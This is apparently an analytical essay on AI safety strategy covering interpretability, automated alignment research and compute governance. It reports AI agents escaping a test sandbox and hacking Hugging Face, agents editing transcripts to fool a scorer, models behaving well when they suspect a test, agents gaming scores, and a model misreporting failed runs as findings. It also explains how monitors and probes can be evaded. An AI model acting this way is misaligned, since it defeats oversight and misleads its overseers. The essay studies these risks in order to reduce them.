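Some interpretability tools add more to capabilities than others, so it makes sense to ask which ones help safety most relative to the capability they add. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (Hobbhahn, 2022) borrows this question from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous to develop a vaccine have created that virus even if they never develop the vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses doesn't require making one more dangerous, and it also protects against threats nobody has identified.

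Hobbhahn thinks many interpretability tools are like the broad vaccine. People can use them on existing models, including models still in training, so they don't have to build or deploy anything more dangerous first. If a tool shows that a model is dangerous, the model's operators can turn it off immediately. Using the same tool to make a model more capable takes further work. Capabilities researchers also don't need to understand a model, because they can try many changes and keep whatever raises its score. Hobbhahn doubts that safety researchers can do the same, because a model that has learned to deceive them may also score well.

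He makes exceptions for studies that explain one phenomenon in depth. His example is Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule. Someone might use that insight to make large models learn general rules sooner. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least because it dealt with toy models far from the frontier, and that any effect on capabilities would be indirect and very hard to predict. Hobbhahn agreed that the research was worth doing.

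The reward hacking probes suggest that how people use a tool matters as much as what kind of tool it is. An evaluator who runs a probe before release learns whether to stop the release, which does little to make the model more capable. A developer who runs the same probe during training, and penalizes whatever it flags, gets a better product but can also ruin the probe. *The Story So Far*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, explains why with the example of a model that represents "cat" by the numbers 0.8, 0 and 0.35. If training penalizes that pattern while thinking about cats still earns rewards, the model will come to represent cats by some other pattern, which the probe won't detect. The most profitable way to use a probe may therefore be the one most likely to make it stop working. A careful developer could save some probes for the final check, but would give up some of the commercial benefit.

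Publishing a tool carries a related risk. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post points out that AI systems learn from the internet, so an advanced system may already know how a published tool works and what its users expect to see. The commenter doubts that most of Hobbhahn's reasons will still hold for the tools that exist when AGI arrives.

### Who reads the model

A large model has far too many parts for people to examine by hand. In 2025 Goodfire guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, and it planned to have language models sort and label the parts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026), a Goodfire study of individual neurons, AI agents wrote the descriptions. Anthropic's tool for turning activations into text goes further, since both of its halves start as copies of the model being examined.

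Anyone who imagines using a finished interpretability tool on the models of 2026 is leaving out the AI that would have to operate it. If reading a model well takes another model of about the same ability, the tool will always arrive alongside models at least as capable as the one doing the reading. The tool might still work on those models. But if a model has learned to hide something, a copy of it might tend to leave the same thing out of its descriptions. An older, more trusted model would be less likely to leave it out, but also less likely to understand what it was reading.

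In April 2025 Amodei described the situation as "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", a phrase that Goodfire quotes with approval. The main point is that a good tool is of little use if it comes too late. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Anthropic aims to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But unlike runners in a race, interpretability and AI can help each other. Better AI speeds up the labeling of neurons, and better labels may speed up AI. A project therefore helps interpretability win only if it speeds up interpretability more than it speeds up AI.

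### What written reasoning already reveals

Around 2024, AI companies began training models to work through hard problems in writing before answering, because this made the models better at mathematics and programming. The written reasoning also gave people and other AI models a record to check for signs of bad intent. Capabilities research had helped safety a great deal, and someone who imagined adding an interpretability tool to the world of 2020 would have missed this. An interpretability tool is now useful only for catching what the written reasoning doesn't already reveal.

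In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the reports that followed. OpenAI said that the monitor it now uses to read written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that it had not been running. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "interpretability".

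According to OpenAI, a by-product of capabilities research that took little extra work would have been enough, and the mistake was leaving it off. This counts against the isolated argument for interpretability. So does the fact that the main model involved was a research model not meant for the public, because a check just before release would have come too late.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read them and researched how to alter or delete them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Henry argues that investigators should also have been able to examine the model's internal computations. These would have provided a second source of evidence, which the agents had not been trying to edit, although the tools for reading such long episodes were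 still immature.

### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor any other known method would reliably find deception in superintelligent AI. The case for interpretability had been that a deceptive AI can say whatever its examiners want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Nanda agreed that an AI could lie in what it says, but thought people had been too uncritical of the claim that its thoughts would be much harder to fake. Today's tools make errors even when a model isn't hiding anything, and nobody can be sure of having found everything relevant in such a complicated system. He made a large exception for the possibility that great numbers of AI systems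 would do the research themselves.

He still wanted the work to continue, because a flawed check is useful if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose that a monitor reading written reasoning misses 20 percent of dangerous actions and a probe misses 50 percent. If their misses are unrelated, then:

Share missed by both = 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%

The poor probe halves the number of dangerous actions that get through, but it adds nothing if it always misses the ones the monitor misses. Even a 10 percent failure rate is a hundred times the 0.1 percent that Nanda tentatively suggests as a standard for high reliability. Combining the probe and the monitor could make early powerful systems considerably safer, but nobody should rely on that combination alone.

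Nanda's team changed its work accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward problems on which it could measure its progress. Nanda opened a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behavior was hard to trust. Anthropic's researchers did not need a full account of how the model worked to find and suppress internal patterns connected with this belief. When they suppressed them, the model behaved somewhat worse.

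A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating models' internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough for a primary line of defense.

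One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Capabilities research produced this source of evidence and may now be removing it. Planners would have overvalued interpretability if they had not foreseen this evidence, and would undervalue it if they assumed the evidence would last. The other, more immediate reasons are that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

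The change also weakens Soares's argument a little. He assumed that the big safety benefits would come after the field had learned enough to improve capabilities. A rough translator that catches some misbehavior this year provides part of the benefit while understanding is still shallow.

### Weighing a tool against time

Suppose that an interpretability tool would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. What researchers learn while building it also brings powerful AI forward by m months, and each of those months would have cut the risk by 0.25 points through other work, such as better security or international agreements. Then:

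Net reduction in risk, in percentage points = 2 − 0.25m

The tool is worth building if m is less than 8. These numbers are invented, but they help show what the disagreement is about. Judging the tool in isolation assumes that m is zero. Someone who opposes all interpretability research because it might help capabilities is implicitly claiming that m is large. Nothing documented so far supports a figure close to eight months, even for the field as a whole. Hyena did not bring powerful AI forward by much, if at all. If another team would have made the same discovery a few weeks later, m is only a few weeks.

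Soares's worry is better understood as a small chance of a large m. If the project has a 95 percent chance of not affecting timing and a 5 percent chance of leading to a new kind of AI that arrives two years sooner, the average m is 1.2 months. That subtracts 0.3 points, and the tool still does much more good than harm. The project would do harm on balance only if the chance of that discovery exceeded one in three. It might be that high for a project close to fully understanding how large models learn, which would be a good reason to keep that project's results private.

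The limit depends just as much on how far each extra month reduces the risk. If governments and companies used the time well and each month cut the risk by 0.5 points, the limit would fall to four months. It would rise to twenty months if they mostly used the time to race each other and each month cut the risk by only 0.1 points.

The calculation also assumes that the tool is finished in time and that people use it. In July 2026 a working monitor didn't help because nobody had turned it on. If developers have only a one-in-four chance of having the tool ready and acting on what it finds, the expected benefit is half a point and the limit drops to two months.

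The benefit can disappear entirely if the tool arrives too late. Suppose the tool needs another 24 months of work and powerful AI is 30 months away. If the research brings powerful AI forward by seven months, it is worthwhile under the formula, because the break-even point is eight months. But powerful AI now arrives after 23 months, one month before the tool. The world has lost seven months of other work, worth 1.75 points, and doesn't have the tool when it is most needed. A cruder monitor that cut the risk by only half a point but was ready within a year would have been better, provided it brought powerful AI forward by less than two months.

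## Automated alignment researchers

Nanda made an exception to his doubts about interpretability for a future in which large numbers of AI systems do the research. Many people have the same hope for alignment as a whole. There are few experienced alignment researchers, but a company with enough chips could run thousands of copies of an AI system day and night. If each copy could do a good researcher's work, the company might get decades of progress in months. Proponents therefore argue that the company should build an automated alignment researcher and let it solve the problem.

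An automated alignment researcher would probably help enormously if nothing else in the world changed. But an AI that can choose an experiment, write the code, read the results and decide what to try next can do so for almost any question in machine learning, including how to make AI more powerful. A company with an automated alignment researcher will almost certainly have an automated capabilities researcher too, possibly the same model with different instructions.

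### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of compute and have it align stronger systems. Because this researcher could be misaligned, the team also planned to find ways of supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided, to automate the search for bad behavior, and to test its methods on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then. The announcement dealt much less with what the rest of the company would do with a human-level AI researcher.

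In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues published the team's best-known paper, which tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the 20 percent of its compute it had promised. Anyone relying on the plan in 2023 had assumed that OpenAI would build the automated researcher and also spend heavily on using it for safety, but the spending fell short long before the researcher existed.

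Leike moved to Anthropic and kept working on the idea. OpenAI kept the goal of an automated researcher, but for AI research in general. In October 2025 it announced that it wanted an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, called GPT-6 Astra the research intern he had wanted. Anthropic still wants to automate alignment research in particular, but its reasoning differs from OpenAI's in 2023, when the automated researcher was meant to get ahead of the problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* explains that automating alignment research becomes more important "as AI begins to build itself", because safety research has to keep pace.

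### Which work AI can take over first

A developer who wants a more capable model usually has a number to improve, such as how well the model predicts text or how many programming problems it solves. AI agents can try thousands of changes and keep whatever improves the number. The developer can also use the number as a reward when training the agents, so they get better at this kind of research with practice. Some alignment research has numbers too, such as how often a model gives in to people who try to make it misbehave, but no test can yet score a plan for controlling a superhuman AI.

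Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought (2026) distinguishes three types of automated alignment work. Empirical work means running experiments on models. Conceptual work includes deciding what the problem is, which experiments are relevant to it and whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. Direct work means aligning a particular system, for instance by writing its training examples and auditing its behavior.

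AI may take over these types of work at different times. Much of the empirical work will probably come first, since it uses the same skills as capability research and its results can often be scored. Companies already automate some of the direct work by having models grade other models' answers and test them for bad behavior. They could hand over most of it before anyone has settled the conceptual questions. AI would then be aligning its successors with methods that nobody has shown to be adequate.

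In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes automating a huge amount of the research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, then using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. He thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, though it is harder to judge than work whose only aim is to improve a metric.

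A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replies that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The critic had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals and found very different figures, and somebody has to work out why they differ before using any of them. If alignment experiments are like this, a shortage of good conceptual work will also delay the empirical work.

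In a forecast from spring 2026, David Africa likewise expected AI to take over only part of the process at first. In the forecast's middle scenario, AI can handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027. Researchers could then hand over open-ended machine learning experiments, but not a full research cycle.

### Two fields moving at different speeds

An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose that a dangerous AI capability is 10 years away at the speed of human researchers, and that a way of making it safe is also 10 years away. AI then takes over a share f of the work in a field and does it 10 times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed:

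Speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/10)

Years needed = 10 / speedup = 10 − 9f

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The part that nobody has sped up comes to dominate the total. If AI does 60 percent of alignment research, alignment takes 4.6 years. If it does 90 percent of capability research, the dangerous capability takes 1.9 years. There are four possible outcomes:

| | People do all alignment research | AI does 60% of alignment research |
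|---|---|---|
| People do all capability research | Safety arrives on time | Safety arrives 5.4 years early |
| AI does 90% of capability research | Safety arrives 8.1 years late | Safety arrives 2.7 years late |

Someone who judges the automated alignment researcher in isolation looks only at the top row and expects safety to arrive 5.4 years early. If the same AI also does capability research, safety arrives 2.7 years late, which is worse than with no automation.

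But this doesn't mean that automating alignment research is a mistake. If companies are going to automate capability research anyway, the relevant comparison is within the bottom row, where automating alignment research cuts the delay from 8.1 years to 2.7. Automating alignment research would do harm only if it caused much of the automation of capability research or made it happen much sooner. A safety team that built the first good research agent in 2023 might have done that. By late 2026 the leading companies were automating capability research for their own reasons, so the bottom row is closer to their situation.

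When the two fields start with equal amounts of work, the delay in years is nine times the difference between the two shares, so safety would arrive on time if AI did the same share of both. A better general-purpose research agent raises both shares, and reduces the delay only if it raises alignment's share by more. That could well happen late, because capability research would have little left to automate while alignment research still had a lot. But by then the dangerous capability might already exist.

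Automating alignment and capabilities work equally helps less if alignment starts out ahead. Suppose alignment needs 8 years of human-speed work and the capability needs 10. If AI does 90 percent of both, the two-year lead shrinks to less than five months, and governments and companies would have only that long to adopt the solution. A two-year lag would shrink in the same way.

Another remedy is to put more labor into safety, but extra AI labor alone would not be enough. Even if AI were infinitely fast, people would still have 4 years of alignment work to do. To finish within 1.9 years, they would have to do their share about three times as fast. That would probably take more than three times as many good researchers, since they can't all work on separate parts of the problem.

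Cotton-Barratt's types help show where those people would be needed. Suppose half of alignment research is empirical, 30 percent is conceptual and 20 percent is direct, and that AI can do 80 percent of the empirical work, 20 percent of the conceptual work and 70 percent of the direct work. These figures give the overall 60 percent. The conceptual work left to people would take 2.4 years, but the dangerous capability would arrive in 1.9 years, so safety would be late even if AI did all the other alignment work instantly.

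The remaining option is for developers to stop just short of the dangerous capability and wait 2.7 years. If AI became better at alignment research and its share of the remaining work rose to 80 percent when the wait began, about 1.6 years would be enough. Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days would cover less than a tenth of the 2.7 years, though developers would repeat it with each much stronger model.

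### What the experiments have measured

Nobody knows the real shares, and 60 and 90 percent may both be too high for current systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November, which show its agents completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents do well at checking training runs but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). The share of tasks completed is not the same as the share of total work, since the unfinished tasks may be the ones that delay everything else.

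Inventing new methods seems to be harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The test covered only one technique, but it was a capability technique, so the result counts against assuming that AI already does nearly all capability research.

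AI does much better at choosing experiments on a fixed problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated this skill from programming. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks can use up to 40 hours on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt:

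Compute multiplier = expert's chip hours ÷ model's chip hours needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so AI's speed at reaching good solutions is improving faster than the quality of its solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 AI solutions and found no fundamentally new component in any of them, or in any of the human solutions.

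The finding most relevant to alignment comes from versions of four tasks in which the models could not see their scores or how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts had seen their scores. But we should expect a large drop like this if research without a clear score is harder to automate.

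Epoch AI has tried to automate its own jobs, which include planning research and writing about it. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October trial in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks. Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent, and that the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones.

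*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A person still has to find the mistakes in every piece of work, so an average of 82 percent is further from automation than it may sound.

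The most impressive result in alignment research itself comes from Anthropic, where Leike and others returned to the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the task of training a strong model, the student, using only labels from a weaker one, the teacher. The teacher often makes mistakes, so the agents need to find a method that leaves the student better than its teacher:

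Performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If, for example, the teacher scores 60 percent and a student trained on correct labels scores 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

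People had chosen the problem and the way of scoring it. The agents did much better when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could change its answer to one question, submit everything again and see whether the score rose.

The best method still worked on new mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another successful method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly.

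Later in 2026, Anthropic gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of problems. Each agent tried to fix one alignment failure, such as deception, and public benchmarks measured its success. Anthropic considers such work comparatively safe to automate because fixes are judged by an objective test rather than by a fallible person. That is an advantage, but a model can pass a test for deception and still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover.

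AI does less well at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that even on these pairs, human researchers would agree only 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

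None of these experiments cleanly separates alignment research from capability research. TasteVal includes work on making models resist harmful prompts, but its multiplier is an average over all the tasks. The weak-to-strong problem is an alignment problem, but a company with cheap, unreliable labels would also want a model that outperforms them. Comparing TasteVal with *TASTE* doesn't separate the two kinds of research either, because TasteVal measures experimental results while *TASTE* measures agreement with people.

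In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguishes safety research from capability research, and easily verified research from research that is hard to verify. The results so far fit the second distinction better. AI does well on easily scored problems in both fields and worse on problems that call for judgment. Alignment would then lag mainly because more of its important work is hard to verify.

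A direct comparison would test the same models on both alignment research and AI self-improvement research, at several levels of difficulty. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) comes closer to this with a benchmark that treats the two as separate subjects. The best model scores only 12 percent overall. Tracking scores on each subject over several generations of models would be more informative than another overall score.

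### Whether anyone would notice unsound work

Optimists reply that an automated researcher doesn't have to be perfectly trustworthy. There may be a period in which AI is good enough to do useful alignment research but not to fool the people and programs checking it. Leike argued in 2022 that evaluating such research is easier than producing it, so people could supervise more work than they could do themselves. The weak-to-strong experiment gives this some support, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. They expect checking to get harder if developers reward agents only for results. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

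The optimists could be right about this period, and alignment research could still be unfinished when the dangerous capability arrives. In the two-speed example, it is only about 41 percent complete at that point, even though every AI system used until then could have been both useful and safe. Carlsmith, in a reply to a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that capability research may be inherently easier to automate, and adds that restraint on capabilities is extremely important even if automating alignment research succeeds.

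Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI never tries to sabotage it. Much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. An AI could therefore make honest mistakes and produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, and a company could release a misaligned system believing it was safe.

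Epoch's trial contains a small example of this kind of error. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so anyone who read only its conclusion would have been misled.

Having other AI systems check automated safety research may not be enough. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A similar bias in judging safety research could lead the checking system to miss the same mistakes as the system that did the research.

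These errors do more damage in alignment than in most capability research. A mistaken idea for making a model more capable is usually noticed because the model's score doesn't improve, but a mistaken argument that a model is safe may have no visible effect until the model does something harmful. If a company's case for releasing a system depends on 20 separate results, each with a 5 percent chance of containing a serious unnoticed flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one result is wrong. Better checking that halved the rate of unnoticed flaws would reduce this to 40 percent. If one model did all the work, its errors would probably be related, so they might appear in many results or in none.

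Careful checking is also slow, and people still do it. If it makes up a tenth of all alignment research, a company can raise AI's share from 60 to 70 percent just by letting AI check its own work. Under the formula, alignment would then finish almost a year sooner, but the company would have less reason to believe the results were sound.

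## Compute governance

Slower capability research would leave more time to do safety research and check it. Many proposals to slow AI development target compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking compute, limiting it or setting conditions on access to it.

### The case for controlling the chips

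Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) repeats four reasons that Sastry and colleagues gave in 2024 for thinking that governments can regulate AI through these chips. Few companies supply the chips, large clusters are hard to hide, regulators can count the chips, and a seller can refuse a particular buyer. These reasons don't apply to ideas, which anyone can copy.

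In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should cap the compute anyone may use to train or run AI, so that nobody builds AGI. Laws would set the caps, and security features inside the chips, similar to those in phones, would help enforce them. Aguirre considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the hardware, and thinks the main thing missing is political will.

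Compute governance would have a good chance of working if governments could put tested safeguards into every chip tomorrow and AI methods stayed as they are. But the safeguards will take years, and in the meantime developers will learn to do more with fewer chips.

### The levers and what they need

Export controls stop companies from selling powerful chips to certain buyers. US rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

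TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. Export controls need rules, officials to enforce them and sellers who know their customers, but no new technology. They don't control how permitted buyers use their chips.

Under a training threshold, developers who use more than a certain number of operations to train a model must report it, test it or ask for permission. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. To enforce a threshold, regulators need honest records from developers or some way of checking them.

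A location check would show whether a chip is still in the country it was sold to. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times it. No signal travels faster than light, so:

Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

A chip in Johor, Malaysia, could reply to a server in neighboring Singapore within a millisecond or two. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. However, someone who extracted the chip's cryptographic key could defeat the check by using a computer in Johor to reply while the chip worked in Shanghai.

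Built-in limits would go further and control what a chip does. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reviews several proposals. The bluntest is a switch that turns off the whole chip, which would also stop harmless work on the same system. Other proposals would require chips to renew a license regularly to keep running, or to report on their work. Inspectors could also tap the connections between chips, since a large training run needs many chips to exchange data constantly. The paper's aim is to let AI run at full speed normally and slow it down only when necessary.

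Most of this is some way off. The same paper cites a finding that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals rather than buildable designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges hardware governance feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice", and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* still lists checking a chip's location and workload as open problems.

Once the safeguard is designed, manufacturers would still have to build it into their chips, data centers would have to install those chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had disabled it. Rival countries would also have to agree to any worldwide limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility, and asks why leading AI nations would accept verification devices in their own chips. It suggests that development banks or governance funds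 subsidize trials in places such as national health systems, where they would be politically easiest.

### A fixed threshold

While governments work through these steps, researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, so each AI capability needs less compute than before. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today:

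Operations needed after t years = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

The compute needed to train an equally capable model is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four, 81 times less than today. A law that covers only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would soon stop applying to new models as capable as the ones that prompted it. After a little over two years, such models would fall below even the European threshold.

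Regulators could lower the threshold threefold every year, but then it would cover more and more developers, including some with small budgets and ordinary purposes. A fixed threshold still works if the aim is to watch the most advanced models, as long as their developers keep using more compute than everyone else.

Falling prices don't show how fast training compute requirements are falling. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This cost can fall because developers train smaller models for longer, chips get cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. Some of these changes leave training compute the same or even raise it. Using 13 instead of 3 in the formula would give a training requirement of only 3.5 × 10²¹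 operations after four years, which is about 350 times too low if threefold is right.

### The chips already in use

Safeguards built into new chips wouldn't affect the old ones. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips triples every year and every chip made from today on carries a safeguard. After two years, unguarded chips would make up only a ninth of the stock. But if training efficiency also tripled each year, those chips could then train nine times as many models of today's level as they can now.

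To see what this means for the most advanced models, suppose also that training one always takes 5 percent of the world's chips. The unguarded chips could then train the following numbers of models at once:

| Years from now | Unguarded share of chips | Models of today's level | Frontier models of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 33% | 60 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 11% | 180 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4% | 540 | 0.7 |

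After three years, all the unguarded chips in the world together could not train a model at the frontier of that time, but they could train 540 models at the level of today's frontier. Old chips break and wear out, but two-thirds of them would have to go out of use every year to cancel the gains in efficiency.

Delay makes the problem much worse. If engineers and governments need three years to get safeguards into production, the unguarded stock grows 27-fold before the first guarded chip appears. Two years after that, unguarded chips are again only 11 percent of the total, but they can train 6,561 times as many models of today's level as the present stock. If the safeguards had started today, the figure would be 243 times.

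AI may change how well the safeguards work. AI-written security proofs could help engineers secure the code that runs inside a chip, but AI can also find flaws in that code. Location checks and license renewals depend on digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the cryptographic algorithms in which their models found weaknesses, so outsiders can't yet tell whether these signatures are at risk. Designers would be wise to use the newer standards, which the companies say are safe, because a chip may stay in service for years.

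### US controls in late 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but within months the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a later deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the rules again. Officials would now decide case by case on licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, instead of refusing them by default.

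In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS told exporters that companies headquartered in China need licenses wherever they operate. The guidance did not tell existing data centers to cut off their customers, so Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad instead of buying them. In November BIS issued a rule to stop companies from getting around the export controls through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

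According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world have needed a license since November 19 if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that work together as one system count as one. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for exports of trained models.

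Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need licenses too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would pass chips on.

The rental limit of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would need more than ten years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, training an equally capable model in 2030 will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could do in about seven weeks. Unless BIS lowers the limit, it would then be more than enough to train such a model.

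Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that he now believed smuggling was happening. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips.

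Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan counts the country it ships to, while China counts the country where the goods were made, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. There would be a gap even without smuggling, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also note that Chinese companies may legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad.

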